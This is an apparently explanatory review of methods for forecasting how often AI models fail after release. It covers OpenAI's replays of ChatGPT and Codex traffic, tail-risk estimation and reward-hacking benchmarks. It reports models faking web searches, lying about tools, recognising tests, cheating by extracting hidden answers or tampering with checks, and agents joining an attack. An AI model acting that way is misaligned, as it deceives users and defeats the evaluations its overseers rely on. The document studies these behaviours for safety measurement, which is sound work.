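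The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. They say this was before GPT-5.4's release, but they also say their measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after the release, which would put the release on 5 March. They later made the replay environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but they report that nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. They had estimated the difficult-prompt rates wrongly, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

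| Stage | Simulation against the previous model's rates | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The simulation thus failed to beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as last time. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the original forecasts had failed in the same way. The p-value for its advantage over the difficult prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers warn against treating this as confirmation because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts of 6 March did not show a significant advantage over either alternative.

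A few categories decided the first comparison. The scoring rule gives more weight to behaviours that occur more often, whether or not they are serious. The simulation lost most on fabricated facts and gained most on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, it would have had the better overall score. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms for fabricated facts, and by July it described the grader for that category as less precise than the others.

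The second method used for comparison was easy to beat. To turn a difficult-prompt score into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. This is more careful than dividing by ten, but three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 gave no disallowed answers to the difficult prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. Across the same nine categories, reusing GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast would have improved on these estimates by nearly as much as the simulation did.

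The researchers point out that their method did better where it matters most. Its forecast was closer than the old rate to the new model's actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the other 9. But using the old rate amounts to forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, so the 8 out of 11 is weaker evidence than it looks. The method's practical value would be as a warning of large changes, and a developer using it that way also needs to know how often it predicts a large change that does not happen.

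OpenAI's announcement reports the successes in categories where rates changed, but omits how the forecasts compared overall with simply using the old rates. Press coverage had the same omission. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, for example, gives the 92% and 54% figures but leaves out the unfavourable comparison, and it quotes no outside critic. Independent researchers can check the arithmetic in the published tables, but they cannot rerun the study because the conversations are private.

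### Calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had run a search. The sum may be right, but a user who sees that the model has been "searching" could reasonably think the answer came from web sources. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour on the list.

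The researchers cite calculator hacking as evidence that the audit works. When they replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before releasing GPT-5.1. The original conversations did not need to contain examples, because the new model produced them. This was a retrospective test on a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

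The forecast of its frequency was much less accurate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Replay errors and changed traffic

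A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The traffic is then the same as in the real deployment, so any difference from the real rate comes from the replay environment. The full error is the product of the two parts:

**Real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate when replaying its own traffic) × (rate when replaying its own traffic ÷ forecast)**

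The first factor measures the effect of the environment, and the second measures the change in traffic. The second was never larger than about 2.5 in either direction, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The two factors can also partly cancel, so some forecasts may be accurate by luck.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replayed responses through a different software system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. Tools are a more lasting problem. A search tool may return different results today than it did in the original conversation, or fail when it previously worked, and several of the misbehaviours on the list depend on what a tool does. The problem is worst for coding agents, where OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' output.

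Changes in traffic mattered less than the researchers had expected, at least between models as similar as these. For a typical category, the real rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between models, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks may be partly responsible. For the categories that varied most, the change of model made the larger difference. The researchers conclude that they should have used only the most recent conversations instead of drawing on a longer period. Because rates vary, a forecast checked after release might look accurate against one fortnight's traffic and less accurate against the next.

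Replaying past conversations is a poor way to forecast how a model will use a new capability. If the next version of ChatGPT could make purchases, for example, old conversations would contain few requests to buy things, so replaying them would reveal little about how the model handles such requests.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replay should also reduce evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), which may have distorted Apollo Research's results for GPT-5. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected some alignment test results.

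The researchers measured it in three ways, all using GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They had a monitor search the model's chain of thought for statements that its alignment was being tested. A second monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

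| | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test by a separate copy | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that its alignment is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The conventional tests included mathematics exams, programming tasks, and tests for scheming and reward hacking. When GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real traffic. According to OpenAI, the separate copy labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

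The first row shows that conventional tests are easy to recognise, but not that a model thinks about being tested while it works, or that it would act differently if it did. The copy that made the judgements had been asked directly, and it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The other two rows are more relevant to the concern because they record what the model was considering as it worked. In the alignment tests, the monitors also judged more often that these thoughts had affected the model's decisions.

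The replay's main advantage over difficult prompts is that it contains trigger situations in their natural proportions. Lower test awareness probably does not explain the advantage, because the difficult prompts also come from real traffic, and OpenAI says that its tests of that kind do not have the awareness problem.

Test awareness could also be more common in the situations that matter for safety, even if the average is low. In the comments on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what prompts models to mention being tested, and whether this happens in those situations. A reply pointed to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, and suggested that these occur in both real and replayed conversations. Broken tools were also one of the main settings in which GPT-5 and o3 deceived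 users. If models suspect a test mainly when something breaks, an awareness rate of a few in 10,000 across all conversations would be a poor estimate of the rate in those where deception is most likely.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last response in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of flagged responses with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

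Forecasts made by replaying WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For most categories of misbehaviour, the average error was less than a factor of three. An auditor who used the WildChat replay to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category would have been right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

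Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either, and the graders for misaligned behaviour rely on it. When the researchers withheld it, the average error for those categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that was not statistically significant. The loss of accuracy probably varies by behaviour. A grader can spot a false claim to have met someone in person from the answer alone, but the study counts a fact as fabricated only if the model's own reasoning indicates that it is untrue.

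WildChat's main attraction is that an outsider could run the same conversations through models from several companies and count failures in the same way for each. However, the study tested its forecasts only against OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may predict ChatGPT traffic better than it predicts a competitor's. It also predates much of today's tool use. An outsider studying ChatGPT can now also start from the real rates OpenAI has published for GPT-5.4 and assume that they persist.

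### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI began publishing forecasts of this kind before it had finished testing them. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the replay as a pilot, used mainly to check that nothing had become much worse. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The study later measured 63.4 per 100,000 in real traffic. The improved replay of 20 April had forecast 36.5, so the revision made the harassment forecast less accurate.

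| System card | Conversations replayed | Harassment forecast per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | GPT-5.2 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 | about 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-5.5 | about 8.6 |

The last figure, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is about a sixth of the figure for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI does not claim a sixfold improvement. It substantially changed its replay system between the two cards, so readers can't compare their forecasts. When OpenAI ran both models through the new system, the only significant changes in disallowed content were a 40% rise in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and a fall of roughly 40% in poor responses on mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Most of the apparent drop in harassment must therefore come from the change in measurement.

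Comparing two replayed models with each other is a sensible response to the fixed bias described earlier. If replays always find about half the real harassment, the ratio between the two models can still be right. OpenAI counted a change as real if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of categories it tested. At that threshold, about one comparison in ten would look significant even if nothing had changed.

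OpenAI also reports how closely the new system reproduces GPT-5.5's real rates when GPT-5.5 replays its own conversations. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be noise, but several for misaligned behaviour were too large. The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. Given the earlier miss, this is reassuring only if the repairs to the environment worked for calculator hacking specifically.

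In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI does not complete the sixth step of the procedure, the check after release. It decided it could not fairly score its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because changes to the system meant the real rates were no longer comparable with the forecasts. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. To do so, it would have to keep the graders and settings used for each forecast, even after building better ones.

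OpenAI's more recent documents give less prominence to forecasts for chat. Its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 lists only difficult prompts under disallowed content. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, also uses difficult examples to test how the company's newest flagship model handles disallowed requests. The simulation result it highlights comes from employees' coding tasks.

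OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In any replay study, graders that rely on the chain of thought may then miss more cases, which would lower both the forecast and the measured rate even if the model deceived users just as often.

### Rare failures, long conversations and harm

The researchers' third preregistered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of turns, and the audit of its real conversations found none. The threshold depends on the sample size and on the researchers' assumption that the audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times, and almost certainly at least 10. If the audit is less reliable than assumed, the true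 threshold is higher. On a hypothetical service that produces 10 million responses a day, a new behaviour just below the threshold would still occur nearly 300 times a day.

For behaviours that already have a grader, OpenAI puts the limit of replay at those occurring in about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate to account for this, and others have tried to extrapolate from common failures to rare ones. For the most serious harms, OpenAI still relies on deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

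The replay also covers only one response at a time. The earlier turns come from a conversation with the old model, so the method can't show how a user would react to the new model's answer or how the model would then respond. The researchers report that simulating several turns did not improve their forecasts in early experiments, but the limitation could still matter for behaviours that build up over a conversation. These may include emotional reliance, where the model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself. Its real rate for GPT-5.4 was three times the forecast, though errors in the replay environment may also have contributed.

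Like the GPT-5 deception figures, the forecasts cover only the model's responses, not the later steps towards harm. The 207 cases of lying about tools per 100,000 turns could include both lies that users saw through at once and lies that led someone to act on an invented result, and the method cannot distinguish them.

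## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model fails once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss the failure. A service that handles a million requests a day still has about a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure each day. For *n* independent requests, each with probability *p* of failure:

**Probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

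When *p* is small, the probability of at least one failure in *n* independent requests is very close to 1 − e^(−np). A 1,000-prompt test therefore has about a 0.1% chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure. At a million requests a day, the failure would occur once a day on average, but about 37% of days would have none and some would have two or more.

A model that passes a test without failing could still fail many times in deployment. If 1,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the conventional 95% upper limit, roughly three divided by the number of prompts), or 3,000 failures in a million requests. OpenAI's replays of past conversations use far larger samples, but they can detect only behaviours that occur in at least about 1 in 200,000 messages. To estimate the rate of anything rarer, researchers have to extrapolate from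 something a test can measure.

### Measuring how close a query came to failing

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method that later researchers have mostly built on or tested, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a response to it shows a given behaviour. A test that takes one response per query records only whether the model failed, whereas elicitation probabilities show how likely it was to fail on each query.

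Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for a deployment of *n* queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one response shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once.

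Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly. Suppose a model receives a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour. The worst-query risk is then one in a million, and the behaviour frequency at a 50% threshold is zero because no query reaches that threshold. But the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query elicits the behaviour, is 63%.

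To forecast the highest probabilities in a large deployment, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the top of many distributions follows a straight line on this scale. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then:

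**ln S(ψ) = aψ + b**

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds, which they convert back into a probability:

**ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a**

**Forecast elicitation probability = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))**

In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth-highest is 1 in 100 million. The other eight of the top ten lie on the line between them, so a = −3.32 and b = −14.28.

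| Volume (*n*) | Score that one query in *n* exceeds | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test that took one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing, yet the forecast is that 100,000 similar queries would include one that produces the behaviour a tenth of the time. This forecast depends heavily on a few test results. If the highest elicitation probability in the test had been 1 in 100,000, a line through that point and the tenth-highest would give a forecast of only about 1 in 90, instead of 1 in 10.

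### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these as the test and forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Sampling enough responses to every query would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the instructions. That probability leaves out every other way the model could give the same information.

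The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal alternative, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Overestimating is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large errors involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

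The method did better on behaviour frequency, where its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with between 3.3 and 4 for the alternative. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

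Jones and colleagues also tested the method on situations where nobody is trying to misuse the model. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that an app's developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. With these prompts in place, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For individual questions, the forecast probability was off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal alternative. A developer would need a forecast for the questions where no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, and for those the errors were larger, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

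All the Claude models in the study date from 2024, and the deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. Extending the line from 90,000 queries to a billion would add another four orders of magnitude without any check on its accuracy.

The forecast did worse in a test on newer models. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the actual figure was about 60 times the forecast.

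They attribute part of the problem to rare kinds of input. In a second experiment, they instructed a model to keep a password secret and gave it prompts that tried to extract the password. They had optimised 0.32% of these prompts to succeed. A test of 44 prompts contains none of the optimised ones about 87% of the time, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. When the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts, and there is no sign in the test that another kind exists, even if the test is a fair random sample.

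To improve the forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its highest scores follow a line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model cut the squared forecast error to about a third. They warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, because the model may learn to move the bad content to a part of the response the score doesn't cover.

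### Estimating the probability of rare responses

Another weakness of the original method is that it relies on the probability of a fixed sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probability that a model gives any response to a query that a grader judges harmful. To show why an evaluator learns little from a single response, they first gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without any tricks to get past the models' restrictions, and sampled 10,000 responses to each.

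| Share of requests with a harmful response | One response, most likely wording | At least one in 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with an elicitation probability of only 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted in the last column, and the percentages there would rise with more sampling. Llama-3.1-8B's 74% is therefore not the rate at which it complies with harmful requests.

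To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, so that harmful responses become common, and sample from that version. Each harmful response then counts according to how much less likely the original model would have been to write it:

**Estimated probability = sum over harmful responses of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version) ÷ number of samples**

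For example, suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful responses in 500 samples, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably need thousands of responses to find one harmful response. In the researchers' tests, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They then used these probabilities to forecast risk on unseen requests. They had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, estimated the risk on 30% of the rewordings, and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so the 30% would contain seven or eight versions of a typical request. The result shows that the method can predict a model's responses to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting its responses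 to new kinds of request. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models. The researchers tried it only on single responses from models that do not reason before answering.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that requires only a model's responses. The models they tested included two recent commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for responses that waste computing power by running far too long and, in the open models, also for endless repetition. Their procedure keeps the prompts with the most severe results, generates variations that are at least as severe, and repeats. They estimate the probability of the final event by multiplying the shares kept at each stage. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and a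 fifth of the last set crosses the threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

That estimate is for prompts assembled mathematically from another model's vocabulary, not for text that users wrote. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses this kind of adaptive sampling, but searches a model's internal activations, partly because text is made of discrete symbols and is hard to vary gradually.

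### Multiplying a failure rate by request volume

A simpler approach is to repeat each test prompt many times, calculate the average failure rate and multiply it by the number of requests the service expects. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, did this with 90 prompts from AIR-Bench, a set of safety tests covering subjects such as fraud, weapons and privacy violations. He sampled 100 responses to each prompt and reported expected failures per 100,000 queries. For two of the models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, he did so under three definitions of failure:

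| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B's expected number of failures varies by a factor of six depending on how failure is defined, even though the responses are the same. The broader definitions also count responses that are unlikely to hurt anyone, such as gibberish or a safe answer that never explicitly refuses.

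Broadwater contrasts these figures with a conventional test that takes three responses per prompt, in which the two models scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. He concludes that repeated sampling reveals risk that shallow testing misses. Repeated sampling does reveal which prompts fail occasionally, but it makes the average score more precise without making it higher or lower on average. Under the conventional test's scoring rules, which give half marks for a response that neither refuses nor causes harm, the responses from the longer test would score only about 0.88 and 0.92. Much of the gap is probably due to some other difference between the two tests, perhaps in how the grader applied the rules.

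### Which volume to use

Broadwater's figure of 19,504 failures per 100,000 queries applies only if every query resembles the 90 test prompts. If 1 query in 1,000 did, and the model never failed on the rest, there would be about 20 failures per 100,000. As in the chain formula, the volume has to be the number of trigger situations, not the total number of queries.

The same applies to extrapolating from the highest scores. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, but in their misuse experiments every query asks for dangerous instructions. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and one in a million asks about a particular substance. The relevant volume is then 1,000, and on the invented line above, the worst of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. An analyst who entered a billion instead would forecast a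 probability of 87% for the worst query. To use these methods, an analyst has to find out separately how many real queries are similar to the test queries.

Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release. If the test were a random sample of real requests, as in OpenAI's replays, the total volume of requests would be the right one to use in the forecast. But the sample has to represent the most dangerous requests well, and a sample that resembles real usage overall may not. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. When they built the password test only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment from the other kinds, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. None of these studies compared its forecasts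 with failures in a deployed model's live traffic.

### When failures are not independent

The formula for at least one failure also assumes that each failure is independent of the others. Broadwater makes the same assumption when he multiplies rate by volume, though the expected number of failures does not actually require it. If the average rate is right, the expected number is right however the failures cluster. Clustering changes how often failures happen and how many happen at once. In this invented comparison, a service handles a million requests a day with an average failure rate of one in a million:

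| Per day | Independent failures | Failures in batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |

If failures came in batches, the service would usually run for years without trouble and then have a thousand failures in one day. A short trial release would almost certainly miss the problem.

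Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share the same weaknesses, and a change that affects many users at once, such as a broken search tool, could make many conversations fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a programming problem on which 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, and a single model had written 11 of them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that even independently written programs can fail together, and warns that AI models checking the same work may share blind spots even when they have different instructions. Agents that communicate can also draw one another into the same failure, as when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

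A test also provides weaker evidence when its responses are correlated. Broadwater's 9,000 responses per model come from only 90 prompts, so they measure the failure rate on those prompts precisely but provide much less information about other prompts of the same kind. He acknowledges that correlated responses would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

Users who adapt cause a different problem, because their requests are no longer random draws. Someone who repeats a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful response has a 63% chance of getting one within 10,000 attempts, and can improve those odds by changing the wording. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful response to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million attempts. For the most effective of the 25 rewordings, the probability was 19%. Grok-3 wrote the rewordings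 without trying to defeat the model's restrictions, whereas a determined user would try to defeat them and would learn from each refusal.

Users can also share queries that produce failures. In the earlier invented example, the worst of 100,000 queries produces a failure a tenth of the time. If the person who finds it posts it online and 1,000 others each try it once, the expected number of failures from those tries is 100. A forecast of total failures could then be far too low, even if it predicted the worst query's failure rate exactly, because it assumed that people would use that query no more often than any other. Developers may also block a query once they notice it, which would make the forecast too high.

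Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who do not adapt, but acknowledge that real ones may. They suggest that developers keep measuring the highest elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast as new queries arrive. This would detect gradual changes in what users ask, but a developer would see a widely shared query only after people had started using it.

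## Coding agents: small average rates and serious incidents

A coding agent works through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. It has more opportunities to misbehave than a chatbot that writes a single answer, and some of its actions are hard to undo. Many tests of these agents check for reward hacking.

### Reward hacking in tests

*BAITBENCH* (2026) sets agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that they are free to ignore. Judges classed between 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) and 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) of each agent's final solutions as reward hacking, and the rate was above 50% for five of the seven agents. A prompt about keeping results valid lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

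These rates depend on what the judges counted as reward hacking. On one task, where the data contained no real pattern to learn, they classed only 16.3% of solutions as reward hacking. Agents often read the answers to the test set and used them to choose between candidate models, but the judges were told not to count this if the submitted solution did not exploit the leaked answers and scored close to chance on fresh data. A stricter definition would have produced a higher rate.

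METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran into the same problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but it doesn't give a percentage.

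METR had wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated:

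| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so its detected rate would not apply directly to an engineer who words requests differently. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

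### Impossible tasks and ordinary work

Some tests make cheating easy to detect by setting tasks that no honest program can pass. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), ImpossibleBench changes the automatic checks on existing programming tasks so that the checks contradict the instructions. An agent can then pass only by tampering with the checks or writing code that treats the checked cases specially. Because every pass is a hack, the tester doesn't have to judge what the agent intended.

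Every run contains a trigger situation, as in the broken-tool tests of GPT-5, so the result does not measure how often agents meet an impossible task in ordinary work. The consequences may also differ in ordinary work, because an engineer may notice that the checks contradict the instructions and fix the conflict, which nobody does in the test.

Difficulty has a similar effect when the task is possible. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 problems from three large open-source projects and checked whether they tried to find the official solution instead of solving the problem themselves. Nearly every model tried, but Gui had chosen problems hard enough to provoke this, and attempts were rare on the easier ones. Gui had also removed the solutions from the environment, so no attempt could succeed.

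*EvilGenie* (2025) reports far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell over time on both, but the paper cannot rule out that the hacking only moved to harder tasks. If it did, and users give newer models harder work, the rate they experience could stay the same while the test score improves.

Tests for reward hacking can also use tasks that are possible to complete. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) set agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an entire operating-system kernel, and gave them checks for each feature separately. They then ran hidden checks that combined the features, as real use would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible checks but fewer of the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward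 hacking, but it will also include honest mistakes, since a program can handle each feature alone and fail on a combination that the agent did not foresee. Anyone measuring the propensity to reward hack has to separate the two, even though a user who receives the faulty program may not care about the difference.

### Replaying employees' coding work

OpenAI extended its chat replay method to Codex, its coding agent, to estimate how often its agents misbehave in ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a sample of about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees. A trajectory is the record of an agent's steps through a task. The researchers kept the start of each trajectory and had a new model continue it.

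Replaying a coding agent's session is harder than replaying a chat, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on those systems could cause the damage the researchers wanted to forecast, so they had another model simulate the tools' responses. The simulator could consult the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

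To check realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had them all. This result covers only one judge, and the researchers had tuned the judge's and the simulator's instructions together over eight rounds. OpenAI reports a score of 42% in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that newer model as the judge. The replay results are more direct evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own trajectories, each kind of misbehaviour occurred at a rate similar to that in real internal use.

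OpenAI replayed each starting point with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and a monitor rated the severity of the last turn from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly always at low severity. For example, it acted when the user had only asked a question, or treated existing work as its own. Both models had a severity 3 rate of 0.01%, and neither reached severity 4.

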